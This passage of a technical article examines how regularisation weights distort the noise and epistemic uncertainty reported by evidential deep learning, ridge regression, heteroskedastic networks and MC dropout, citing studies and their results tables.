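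People often use a very small λ, which makes the reported noise accurate in the limit. At λ = 0.0001, the formula puts the reported noise within about 0.0002 nats of the truth for the 90% listing and at 0.009 nats for the unambiguous photograph, which is close enough for almost any purpose. However, the epistemic part then falls to nearly zero on every input like the training data, even where the network has learned very little. With limited data, the network's errors would then appear as noise, as they did with the constant fitted to a sine wave.

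Large values of λ are easier to detect. If a model predicts a 63% chance of a sale for houses that sell 90% of the time, a simple comparison with held-out sales will show the error. At λ = 0.01 the model predicts 89%, and detecting the difference would take thousands of sales.

### Why the loss cannot reward an honest curve

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argued in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a better loss would not solve the problem. A network that predicts a probability has a true probability to approach, but a second-order distribution describes someone's state of knowledge, so the data contain no true version of it.

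Bengs and colleagues began with the loss without a regulariser. Suppose Ben must submit a curve for his coin, and his penalty is the average of −log q over that curve, where q is the probability of whichever face comes up. If he honestly submits his flat curve, his penalty is 1 nat. If he claims to be certain that the coin is fair, his penalty is only 0.693 nats whichever way it lands, so he does better by feigning certainty. They proved that this happens for any loss with the usual curved shape, including squared error, and at any sample size.

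With the regulariser added, the curve with the lowest expected penalty shows a fixed amount of doubt instead of exaggerated certainty. At λ = 0.1, for a coin that lands heads half the time, that curve is Beta(6, 6). Ben and Anna would both do best to submit it, although his honest curve is Beta(1, 1) and hers is Beta(501, 501).

Anna and Ben get the same answer because each toss produces a single label and both think heads has a 50% chance, so they expect the same penalty for any given curve. This is true for any loss that compares a curve with one label, so no such loss can make Anna's honest curve uniquely best for her and Ben's uniquely best for him.

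Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) reach this conclusion with a more technical argument in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They call a loss proper if an honest report scores at least as well as any other, and strictly proper if it scores better than every other. Their theorem for classification shows that not even a proper loss exists under certain conditions, which they admit are "not entirely exhaustive".

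That theorem is too strong as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the averaged prediction meets their first condition, and an honest curve does minimise it, but so does every dishonest curve with the same average, so the loss does not favour the honest one. The weaker conclusion, that no such loss is strictly proper, still holds because it follows directly from the comparison of Anna and Ben.

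Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of the data needed to learn a distribution over probabilities in the ordinary way. A network would need to observe many true probabilities for the same input, but each input has only one. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which will influence the answer.

Their argument applies to losses that use one label at a time. If Anna and Ben each had to give the probability that two tosses of their own coin would match, Anna would say almost exactly one-half, and Ben would say two-thirds because his coin may be heavily biased. Repeated labels for the same input therefore carry information that a single label does not, though most datasets lack them.

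Shen and colleagues agree with the main concern of both papers but criticise them. They found that two proofs in the 2022 paper treat the entropy of an infinitely narrow spike as zero, when for a continuous quantity it is minus infinity. One of the affected theorems, about values of λ that are too small, no longer holds. According to the other, the network never becomes certain of the truth if λ is too large. Shen and colleagues replace this with the stronger result that it never does so for any λ above zero.

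They also object that the 2023 result has limited reach because evidential methods minimise a divergence from a target distribution. This is a fair point about methods that train a network to copy the spread of an ensemble, since the target then comes from the ensemble and not from a label. It is less convincing for the four methods in their own experiments, because they prove that those methods' losses amount to comparing a Dirichlet with one label at a time.

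Bengs and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that because the loss applies the prior to every example, the prior's influence does not fade. Yet in their simulations of a fair coin at λ = 1, the entropy of the best second-order distribution falls from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. The values in their table depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ, as they would if the regulariser counted once for the whole dataset, like an ordinary prior. The table shows how strongly λ affects the result when data are scarce, but it doesn't illustrate uncertainty that never fades.

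### Why the scores can still be useful

According to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), many researchers consider evidential networks state of the art for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, resisting deliberately misleading inputs and choosing which data to label. Someone who only needs to rank inputs by uncertainty might reasonably not care whether 0.038 nats is the right amount.

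The test results partly support this. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to tell its test photographs from unfamiliar images: house numbers, pictures of clothing, photographs from the larger TinyImageNet collection, and distorted copies of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The scores are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five runs, and guessing would score 50.

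| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Distorted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Original evidential method | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Reverse Prior Network | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |

The first three methods do well. The Natural Posterior Network mostly ranks unfamiliar images as more familiar than the test photographs, but using the entropy of the Dirichlet itself instead of mutual information raises its scores to between 54.6 and 69.7. Success also depends on the task. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Belief Matching scores between 64.8 and 74.6.

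Shen and colleagues explain the good scores by comparing evidential networks with energy-based out-of-distribution detectors. An ordinary classifier computes a positive number for each class and divides each by their sum to get probabilities. The size of the sum doesn't affect the prediction, so a detector can use it to indicate how familiar an input is. Training makes the sum large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones.

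Similarly, an evidential classifier's loss pushes its pseudo-count towards K + 1/λ on the training data. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, that is 10,010. If the pseudo-count for a strange image is closer to 10, the value for a flat distribution, the gap is easy to detect. This detection can work even if the pseudo-count doesn't measure the network's epistemic uncertainty.

If this explanation is right, a smaller λ should help, because it widens the gap. Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values always gave better detection. They also replaced the loss with one that has no Bayesian justification, the squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of fixed targets. The networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as before, which is good evidence that the Dirichlet theory isn't what makes the scores work.

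The comparison is closest for the Reverse Prior Network, which trains on unfamiliar images and learns to output a flat distribution for them. The other methods do not train on such images, and their losses have no term that lowers the pseudo-count outside the training data, so whether it falls there depends on how the network generalizes. In the experiment with three clusters of points, Belief Matching could not distinguish the region of the training data from the space around it, even though it was the best of these methods on most of the CIFAR-10 tests. The explanation therefore identifies the quantity that detects unfamiliar images, but it does not show why networks so often respond correctly to these images without being trained to do so.

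A familiarity score is also narrower than what people usually mean by epistemic uncertainty. It may help flag a photograph of a house number sent to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. But a lender can't use it to judge whether a hundred more houseboat sales would improve the predictions, because the loss pushes the pseudo-count for houseboats towards the same value as for terraces.

### Choosing λ by performance

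Even if no value of λ makes the uncertainty correct, people can still choose one that makes the scores useful. The values that worked best in recent experiments differ from those Shen and colleagues consider best.

Yang, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Bi-level Meta-Policy Control for Dynamic Uncertainty Calibration in Evidential Deep Learning*, trained evidential classifiers with four values of λ. They measured accuracy, calibration error (the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) and what they call misclassification uncertainty error. This last measure is the average of the share of correct answers whose uncertainty is above a chosen threshold and the share of wrong answers whose uncertainty is below it.

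| Dataset and measure | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.113 | 0.131 | 0.086 | 0.137 |
| CIFAR-10, misclassification uncertainty error | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.270 | 0.151 |
| House numbers, accuracy | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.859 | 0.754 |
| House numbers, calibration error | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.207 |
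| House numbers, misclassification uncertainty error | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.086 |

On CIFAR-10, the best λ differs for each measure. Uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones best at λ = 10, the value with the lowest accuracy, whereas out-of-distribution detection worked better with small values.

These networks were far from the ideal limit, in which λ would not affect accuracy because adding 1 to every parameter does not change which class is most probable. An accuracy of 60% is also low for CIFAR-10, where networks of this kind can exceed 90%, so the best λ for a well-trained network may be different. Yang and colleagues did not measure reported noise separately, so their results show that λ affects performance but do not test the formula.

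*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) varied λ in networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause mistakes. The uncertainty scores on clean and corrupted images improved as λ rose, but robustness to attack was highest at intermediate values. Small, intermediate and large weights have each performed best on some measure.

Yang and colleagues address this by having a second network adjust λ and the starting distribution during training, rewarding it for accuracy and for good uncertainty scores. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy from 59.7% to 71.8% and cut the misclassification uncertainty error from 0.294 to 0.255. They say the method improves calibration, but in their table the calibration error rises from 0.131 to 0.413. Increasing the reward for calibration tenfold brought that error down to 0.128, with accuracy almost unchanged at 71.3%.

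Tuning λ this way can produce a better classifier or a better ranking of doubtful cases. But none of the tuning criteria compares the reported noise with the true noise, so two teams that tune λ sensibly for different tasks could report different amounts of noise in the same photographs.

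## How a loss weight distorts reported noise in evidential regression

In evidential classification, the loss weight λ pushes a network towards a definite pseudo-count, even if it is the wrong one. In evidential regression, where the outcome is a number such as a house price, the regulariser and the course of training determine the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while the part of the loss that measures fit does not.

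### Four outputs for every prediction

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, introduced the standard method. For each listing, their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a second-order distribution over bell curves. To draw a price from it:

1. Draw a noise variance σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard family for positive numbers, with parameters α and β.
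2. Draw an average price μ from a bell curve centred on γ with variance σ²/ν.
3. Draw the price itself from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ².

The prediction is γ. The larger ν is, the closer μ stays to γ, so ν works as a pseudo-count for the mean. The other two describe the noise level, with β setting its scale and α setting how precisely the network claims to know it. Amini and colleagues read the split as

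reported noise = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

The epistemic uncertainty is the aleatoric uncertainty divided by ν. When estimating depth from photographs, evidential regression took 0.003 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.010 seconds for an ensemble of five networks with similar accuracy.

The loss for a house that sold for y is

fit term + λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

The fit term is the negative log-likelihood of the price under the average of all the candidate bell curves. This average is a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails, especially when α is small.

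The regulariser penalises large values of ν and α, the "evidence", in proportion to the error. Amini and colleagues could not use the usual regulariser from classification, because the divergence from a distribution with zero evidence is undefined in regression. Allowing a tiny amount of evidence made the divergence defined, but the results then depended heavily on the amount chosen.

The replacement regulariser counts total evidence as 2ν + α, but *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) pointed out that ν + 2α would be more natural, because in the standard reading of these parameters the mean rests on ν imaginary observations and the variance on 2α. The regulariser also depends on the units of y, because it scales with the prediction error. Switching from thousands of pounds to pounds multiplies it by a thousand but only adds a constant to the fit term, so λ = 0.01 has a different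 effect on different datasets.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020) praised the method's simplicity and results but said one reviewer had "raised some concerns about why this works".

### The same fit with different splits

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) showed in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that the fit term cannot determine β and ν separately, because it depends on them only through β(1 + ν)/ν. If ν changes and β changes to compensate, the t-distribution stays the same.

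Take α = 2 and measure prices in tens of thousands of pounds:

| β | ν | β(1 + ν)/ν | Reported noise (variance) | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1.98 | 99 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |

The fit term is the same in every row, whatever the house sells for. If it sells for £10,000 more than γ, for example, the term is 1.54. But a lender would pay for more valuations if given the first row, and would conclude that they were pointless if given the last.

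The last column shows the total variance, which the sales records can determine. It is the sum of the two formulas, β(1 + ν)/(ν(α − 1)), and contains the same combination of β and ν as the fit term. The share of the total that counts as noise is ν/(1 + ν), which the records cannot determine because the fit term does not determine ν separately from β.

Likelihood scores on test data also cannot show whether the split is right. Amini and colleagues reported that their method matched or beat ensembles and dropout in log-likelihood on nine standard datasets, within statistical error. That is good evidence about the total uncertainty, but any row of the table above would have scored the same. *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (2026) notes that giving a network's output a probabilistic interpretation does not mean that the loss can identify that output.

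### Where the regulariser leads

Suppose the network has already found the right γ and total uncertainty. Most sale prices still differ from γ because of noise, so the regulariser is above zero, and lowering ν reduces it. The network can lower ν and β together without worsening the fit, so the loss keeps falling until ν reaches zero. At that point the reported noise is zero and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. This happens for any λ above zero and any amount of data.

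Setting λ to zero does not help, because every row of the table then has the same loss, and which row the model learns depends on the random starting parameters and the training procedure.

In practice, training stops long before ν reaches zero. The push on ν is proportional to λ times the error, so λ affects how far ν has fallen by then. For the same number of training steps, a larger λ should give less reported noise and more epistemic uncertainty. Training for longer should have the same effect.

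Amini and colleagues, by contrast, report that in their experiments a larger λ increased epistemic uncertainty while aleatoric uncertainty stayed constant. This is possible as long as ν is large. If ν falls from 100 to 20, the epistemic share of the total grows almost fivefold, from 1% to 4.8%, but the aleatoric share drops only from 99% to 95%, which would be hard to see on a plot. Below ν = 1, however, more than half of the total is epistemic.

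### A curve with known noise

Meinert and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments. They drew 1,000 points from y = x³, with x between −4 and 4, and added noise with a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. They trained a small network with λ = 0.01 for 500 passes through the data, and did this 50 times with different random seeds.

A correct split would have reported noise of 3 at every x. Instead, the reported noise varied with x and peaked at only about 0.7. The width of the fitted t-distribution, √(β(1 + ν)/(αν)), was close to 3, so the network had learned how much the data scatter, but the formulas attributed nearly all of that scatter to epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues found that α settled near 2, which implies that ν was only about 0.03 at the peak. More than 95% of the total variance there therefore counted as epistemic, even though the network had 1,000 training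 points for a smooth curve.

The epistemic estimate nevertheless had a sensible shape, rising where there was no training data. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the network learning some regions more slowly than others. At x = 4 the curve reaches 64, so a network that starts out predicting roughly zero has an error of about 64. Near x = 0, the error is mostly noise and averages about 2.4. Early in training, the loss therefore pushes ν down more than 25 times as strongly at the ends as in the middle. By the time the network has learned the curve, ν is lowest where learning took longest. It barely rises afterwards, because nothing in the fit term increases it.

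On this account, the "epistemic" output mostly reflects how slowly the prediction converged at each point. Slow convergence often coincides with sparse data or a difficult function, so the output can be useful. But its size can't be interpreted as a variance, and Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative changes in it are informative. The same mechanism explains the shape of the reported noise, which makes up the largest share of the total in the middle, where ν is highest.

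They also tried to isolate the effect by adding a separate ν, with the same kind of penalty, to an ordinary loss. Training drove ν to practically zero even when λ was very small. Deep evidential regression works partly because its parameters are hard to optimise. The width of the t-distribution ties ν to β and α, which slows the fall in ν enough to leave usable differences between inputs.

### Redefining the two parts

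Meinert and colleagues propose reading the outputs differently:

reported noise = √(β(1 + ν)/(αν)), the width of the t-distribution

epistemic uncertainty = 1/√ν

The new noise figure is 1 in both the ν = 1 and ν = 4 rows of the table, so it no longer depends on ν, which the fit does not determine. In the x³ experiment, it is close to the true value of 3. The epistemic figure is 1 in one row and 0.5 in the other, so it is as arbitrary as before. It is also a unitless ratio, so the noise and epistemic figures no longer add up to a total.

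The new figure still includes the model's own error, as does any noise estimate learned from residuals. Meinert and colleagues saw this when their network could not fit a function that is zero except for a very narrow spike. The noise estimate rose around the spike although the true noise did not.

In that experiment, the noise also affected the epistemic uncertainty. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the spike and 0.1 to the right, and the original regulariser produced higher epistemic uncertainty on the right because noise enlarges the errors that push ν down. Dividing each error by the predicted width removed most of this difference. It also makes λ independent of the units of y. However, results varied more between random seeds in the version tested, which replaced the t-distribution with a normal distribution.

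Their last test returned to estimating depth from photographs, using the original code and more than 27,000 training images. The original epistemic estimate was nearly identical to the width of the t-distribution, their newly proposed measure of noise. This would be expected if ν was small, because the epistemic part then makes up almost all of the total. The redefined estimate, 1/√ν, was less helpful for finding large errors.

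Meinert and colleagues then trained a network with a plain variance output and no regulariser. Its predicted standard deviation also separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Longer training improved this separation but worsened calibration. They suggest that predicted standard deviations are too large wherever the model is badly wrong, and that in data with little real noise this excess can act as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. If so, the four-parameter distribution contributes little to the success on depth images.

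### Comparing the spread with retrained networks

Meinert later worked with Jürgens, Bengs and others on a broader test, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* It compared learned second-order distributions with a "reference distribution", the range of predictions for one input from ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh dataset of the same size. Jiménez and colleagues built the reference for their eight methods in much the same way.

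Jürgens and colleagues do not present this as the one true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network and how it is trained. But a method meant to estimate what a network has yet to learn should come reasonably close to it.

Their theory distinguishes two ways of building the loss. The first, used in deep evidential regression, averages the candidate distributions and scores the average. The second, used in the classification losses with a Dirichlet distribution, scores each candidate and averages the scores.

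Without a regulariser, the second kind rewards feigned certainty, as Bengs and colleagues had shown for classes. Jürgens and colleagues extend this to regression and counts. For the first kind, the answer depends on the type of outcome:

- For classes, only the average prediction affects the fit. Anna's narrow curve and Ben's flat one fit any single toss equally well.
- For numbers such as prices, the fit leaves the trade-off between β and ν open.
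- For counts, the fit does determine the second-order distribution.

The result for counts determines a distribution, but that distribution need not describe ignorance. Suppose houses with a certain listing get 10 viewings a week on average, with a variance of 15. The standard model for counts, the Poisson distribution, has a variance equal to its mean. The best fit matches the extra 5 with a spread of belief over different average rates, so that 5 is counted as epistemic variance however many weeks of records there are. If the variance were exactly 10, the best fit would have no spread.

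Adding a regulariser selects one answer, but Jürgens and colleagues argue that the selection is arbitrary. They study regularisers that pull the second-order distribution towards a fixed one, and prove that choosing λ is equivalent to setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole. Nothing ties that budget to the spread of the reference distribution. Their theorem is weaker than this argument, because they prove only that some λ gives the wrong distribution for some input. Another λ might give the right one.

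Under their entropy formula for regression, a regulariser that rewards high entropy selects ν = 2 among all settings with the same fit. At the minimum of the loss, two-thirds of the total variance is therefore reported as noise and one-third as epistemic, for every listing, every λ above zero and any amount of data. If the entropy were computed over the standard deviation σ instead of the variance σ², the regulariser would select ν = 1 and the split would be half and half. The result changes because entropy depends on the choice of variable, just as a uniform distribution over a cube's side length is not uniform over its volume.

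The experiments cover classification and regression, but not counts. For classification, the chance of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), with training inputs between 0 and 0.5. Jürgens and colleagues built the reference from 100 retrained networks and used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. The unregularised loss that averages scores gave almost no spread. A regulariser with λ = 0.01 widened the spread, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. They then tried λ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and the distance from the reference remained fairly large at every value, both inside and outside the range of the data.

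They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points, changing only the random starting parameters. With the loss that scores the average, the learned parameters varied widely from run to run, as expected if the data do not determine them. Regularisation reduced that variation considerably, which can easily make it look as if the data determine the parameters.

The regression experiment used the x³ curve again. The average predictions were very close to the reference, but the epistemic spread was not, with or without a regulariser. The regularised networks used the entropy regulariser, so the experiment does not directly test the penalty that Amini and colleagues designed.

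### Why people still use it

Meinert and colleagues call deep evidential regression a heuristic and recommend validating it carefully for each application. They do not advise abandoning it, since ranking cases well by uncertainty is enough when the uncertain ones go to a person.

Some recent work uses the original method almost unchanged. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) uses the standard regulariser with λ = 0.1 and interprets the aleatoric output as ambiguity in the scribes' handwriting. It also gives β/(ν(α − 1)), the formula for the epistemic part, as the total variance. This total would approach zero as ν grew, however ambiguous the handwriting was.

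*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, uses evidential outputs more cautiously. It uses only the epistemic output, to set how strongly it relies on prior assumptions, and takes the noise from a model of the measurements. The paper says the evidential outputs may be "useful heuristics" and need not be exact Bayesian uncertainties.

Another response is to remove the freedom in the fit by fixing the ratio of two parameters. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, where they trained networks to replace slow calculations of particle collisions. They dropped the regulariser and set 2α = rν, usually with r = 1. On clean data this was about as accurate as the regularised version, with errors of around 0.003%. When they added noise in a narrow range of collision energies, the regularised version did "significantly worse", so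 they continued with the fixed ratio. It recovered the expected pattern when the added noise was 1% or 10%, but blurred the edges at 0.1%.

Fixing the ratio makes the split unique but doesn't make it correct. α now determines ν, and the heaviness of the data's tails determines α. If the best-fitting t-distribution has α = 2, then setting r = 1 gives ν = 4 and an epistemic share of 20%. Setting r = 4 gives ν = 1 and a share of 50% for the same fit. The hyperparameter r therefore sets the split much as λ did, and heavy tails in the data raise the epistemic share even if the network has nothing left to learn.

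Bahl and colleagues also removed all training data from a range of energies, which should raise epistemic uncertainty there. It rose for an ensemble and for a Bayesian network, but both outputs of evidential regression stayed flat across the gap. The abstract nonetheless lists evidential regression among the methods that identify noise or gaps. The predictions inside the gap were good because the function hardly changes there, but the training data included nothing from that range to show this.

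*PEEL* (2026) instead adds new information by training the noise output for CT images on variances from repeated simulations of the scanner. The fit determines α and the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so knowing the noise variance as well is enough to solve for β and ν. In the earlier example, where α = 2 and the combination equals 2, a simulated noise variance of 1.6 gives β = 1.6 and ν = 4, which rules out the other rows.

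The effect of λ is easy to see in a study of drug binding. Hong, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction via Reliability-Aware Multi-Engine Fusion*, combine four programs that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and give each one an evidential output. They tried four values of λ, with 20 random seeds for each:

| λ | Mean absolute error | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
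|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.824 | 0.014 | 1.463 |
| 0.005 | 0.816 | 0.027 | 1.474 |
| 0.01 | 0.814 | 0.042 | 1.491 |
| 0.05 | 0.823 | 0.078 | 1.596 |

Calibration error grew more than fivefold while accuracy barely changed. Someone who chose λ by accuracy alone would have picked 0.01 and tripled the calibration error. The error probably grew because the regulariser also penalises α, which changes the tails of the predicted distribution and therefore the total uncertainty. These scores measure only the total, so they cannot show which λ best separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

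Hong and colleagues chose a loss weight of 0.001. Keeping only the 10% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty (about 24 of the 242 protein–molecule pairs in the test set) then cut the average error by 25.7%, which is valuable to a laboratory that can test only a few molecules. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from combining the four programs. A single evidential network had an average calibration error of 0.052, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary network with a variance output, though both figures varied considerably between seeds.

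## Testing whether a hyperparameter's effect is harmless

Hong and colleagues' calibration error changed with λ, but almost any estimate from limited data depends on settings like this one. Reported noise that varies with λ therefore does not by itself discredit a method.

It matters more what happens as data accumulate and whether the data can correct the setting. A hyperparameter can affect reported noise in three ways:

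- **A lasting effect.** The setting determines what the method would report with unlimited data. Evidential classification is the clearest example, because λ fixes the pseudo-count however many labels the network sees.
- **A fading effect.** The setting biases the estimate when data are scarce, but the bias shrinks towards zero as they accumulate.
- **A noise assumption.** The setting amounts to a claim about how noisy the data are, and the data can show that the claim is wrong.

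### One penalty, two outcomes

The same penalty can have a fading effect in one program and a lasting effect in another. Suppose y = wx + noise, where w = 1, x is either −1 or 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. Someone estimates w by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λw², and reports the average squared residual as the estimated noise variance.

If the loss is the sum of the squared errors plus λw², the penalty pulls w towards zero as strongly as λ extra data points with y = 0 would. The fitted w is about n/(n + λ), and

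reported noise ≈ 0.25 + (λ/(n + λ))²

If the loss instead averages the squared errors, n cancels out. The fitted w is about 1/(1 + λ), and

reported noise ≈ 0.25 + (λ/(1 + λ))²

| Data points | Errors summed, λ = 10 | Errors averaged, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.258 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

These figures ignore sampling error in w. Including it would lower both values in the first row to about 0.48, because w is fitted slightly to the noise, and would change the other values by less than 0.003.

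With ten data points the two programs are identical, so no experiment at that size could distinguish an effect that fades as data grows from one that lasts. With n data points, λ in the averaged loss has the same effect as nλ in the summed loss.

*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) sums the errors, while *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) averages them. Neural network training code usually averages the errors over each batch of examples and keeps the penalty fixed, so the effect lasts unless someone changes λ.

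People often do change λ as the dataset grows. In this example, the λ that gives the most accurate w is 0.25 for the summed loss at every sample size, which is 0.25/n for the averaged loss. The effect will therefore fade under either convention if λ is retuned whenever the dataset grows, but not if it is tuned on a small pilot sample and kept for the full dataset.

### When regularisation decides what is noise

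In ridge regression, reported noise changes smoothly with λ. In a flexible network it can jump. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained one network to predict the mean and another to predict the noise, each with its own penalty. The balance between the penalties largely decided whether the model fitted the variation in the data or called it noise:

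| Regularisation | Predicted mean | Reported noise |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong on both networks | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the noise | Flat | Accounts for nearly all the variation |
| Weak on the mean | Passes through almost every training point | Almost zero |
| Enough on the mean, very weak on the noise | Does not overfit | Matches each residual |
| A fairly narrow range in between | Follows the main pattern | Follows changes in the scatter |

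The same data can therefore look like pure signal or pure noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained six networks at each setting, on simulated data and on four of the UCI datasets, and found sharp boundaries between some of these outcomes. With little regularisation, results also varied greatly from run to run.

Their loss averages over the data, so with fixed penalties the effect persists as the dataset grows, as it does in averaged ridge regression. Their equations also imply that regularisation acts more strongly where inputs are sparse. A house-price model trained on many terraces and few houseboats would then predict a flatter pattern of prices for houseboats than for terraces, and would report more of the variation in houseboat prices as noise.

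*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that both penalties must be above zero. If the noise has no penalty, the mean can pass exactly through one point, and the loss then falls without limit as the predicted noise at that point approaches zero. If the mean has no penalty, it can pass through every point, and the predicted noise can approach zero everywhere.

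In their theory, making both penalties positive still doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. The penalties measure how quickly each function changes, so a constant noise level has zero penalty, however small it is. A mean that passes through every point has a finite penalty, which the gain from shrinking the noise can always outweigh. The proof that a solution exists therefore also assumes a minimum noise level, which someone would have to choose.

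Wong-Toi and colleagues suggest looking for good settings along one line through the grid of penalties, which greatly reduces the number of models to train. The line starts with strong regularisation mostly on the mean and ends with weak regularisation mostly on the noise. On data about the strength of concrete, their search had an average test error of 0.11, while Seitzer and colleagues' loss with its weighting exponent was very unstable and averaged 14.99. On power-plant data, Seitzer and colleagues' loss did slightly better than the search, with an error of 0.03 against 0.04.

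The search does not always find a useful mean. On the housing data, the error was 1.22 in all six runs. The rescaled prices had a variance of 1, so predicting the average price for every house would score about as well.

Their selection method also favours noise estimates that are too low, because it scores models by how closely the predicted standard deviation matches the size of each residual. For Gaussian noise, the average size of a residual is 0.80 standard deviations, so the best-scoring noise variance is about 36% too low even if the predicted mean is perfect.

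### Settings that state a noise level

Some settings describe the data as well as the training. Ridge regression has a Bayesian reading, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write out. If the prior for w is a bell curve centred on zero, then for the summed loss

λ = noise variance / prior variance of w

So λ = 10 implies a particular noise variance only once we assume a prior variance for w. If the noise variance is 0.25, its true value, then the prior variance is 0.025, and the true w of 1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. If the prior variance is 1, the noise variance must be 10, forty times its true value. Both pairs of variances give the same fitted line, but with ten data points the epistemic variance is 0.0125 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

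Even ten observations can provide strong evidence against both claims. If the noise variance were 10, squared residuals averaging 0.5 would be extremely unlikely. We can test the prior variance with the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigned to the training data before learning from them. If the unpenalised slope is exactly 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the data are about 3,000 times as probable with a prior variance of 1 as with 0.025.

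A noise assumption affects predictions as well as reported uncertainty. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) fitted two Gaussian processes to the same points with the same type of similarity rule. The predicted curve ran through nearly all the points when the assumed noise variance was 0.01, but when it was 1, the curve missed many of them and the model treated the gaps as noise.

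### The noise level implied by dropout

Test-time dropout contains a noise assumption that is easy to overlook. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on the squared parameters) approximates Bayesian inference with a particular noise level. For a loss that averages half the squared error,

implied noise variance = 2nλ/(pl²)

Here n is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay, p is the probability of keeping a unit, and l is a length-scale that expresses how smooth the modeller expects the function to be. The total predictive variance is this number plus the variance between dropout runs.

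Suppose a house-price model is trained on 1,000 sales with a weight decay of 0.0001, a dropout rate of 10% (so p = 0.9) and a length-scale of 1. The implied noise variance is 0.22. With 10,000 sales and the same settings, it is 2.2. If the prices have been rescaled to a total variance of 1, the implied noise variance is now more than twice the total variance of the data. Keeping it at 0.22 would require reducing the weight decay to 0.00001.

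The length-scale is also a free choice, and doubling it divides the implied noise by four. People who add a variance output, as Kendall and Gal did, don't need this formula to estimate the noise, but the dropout rate still affects the epistemic uncertainty.

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread between dropout runs need not shrink as data accumulate. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes the problem to the fixed dropout rate. Osband and colleagues later proved that copying a dataset many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because copying doesn't change the average loss. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, and copies contain no new information. But a thousand new sales with the same pattern of prices wouldn't change the average loss either, so they wouldn't reduce the spread.

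Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's calculation for a very simple network, which predicts a constant by adding up K equal parameters. If each parameter drops out with probability d and the average outcome is ȳ, then

dropout variance = Kd(1 − d)ȳ² / (K(1 − d) + d)²

The formula includes neither the number of data points nor their noise. The variance also grows with the square of the outcome, so a £600,000 house would get twice the standard deviation of a £300,000 house.

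They tested the formula with 500 parameters and 3,200 data points with a mean of about 10. The last column below gives the usual variance of the mean of 3,200 points, a reasonable standard for how uncertain the network should be.

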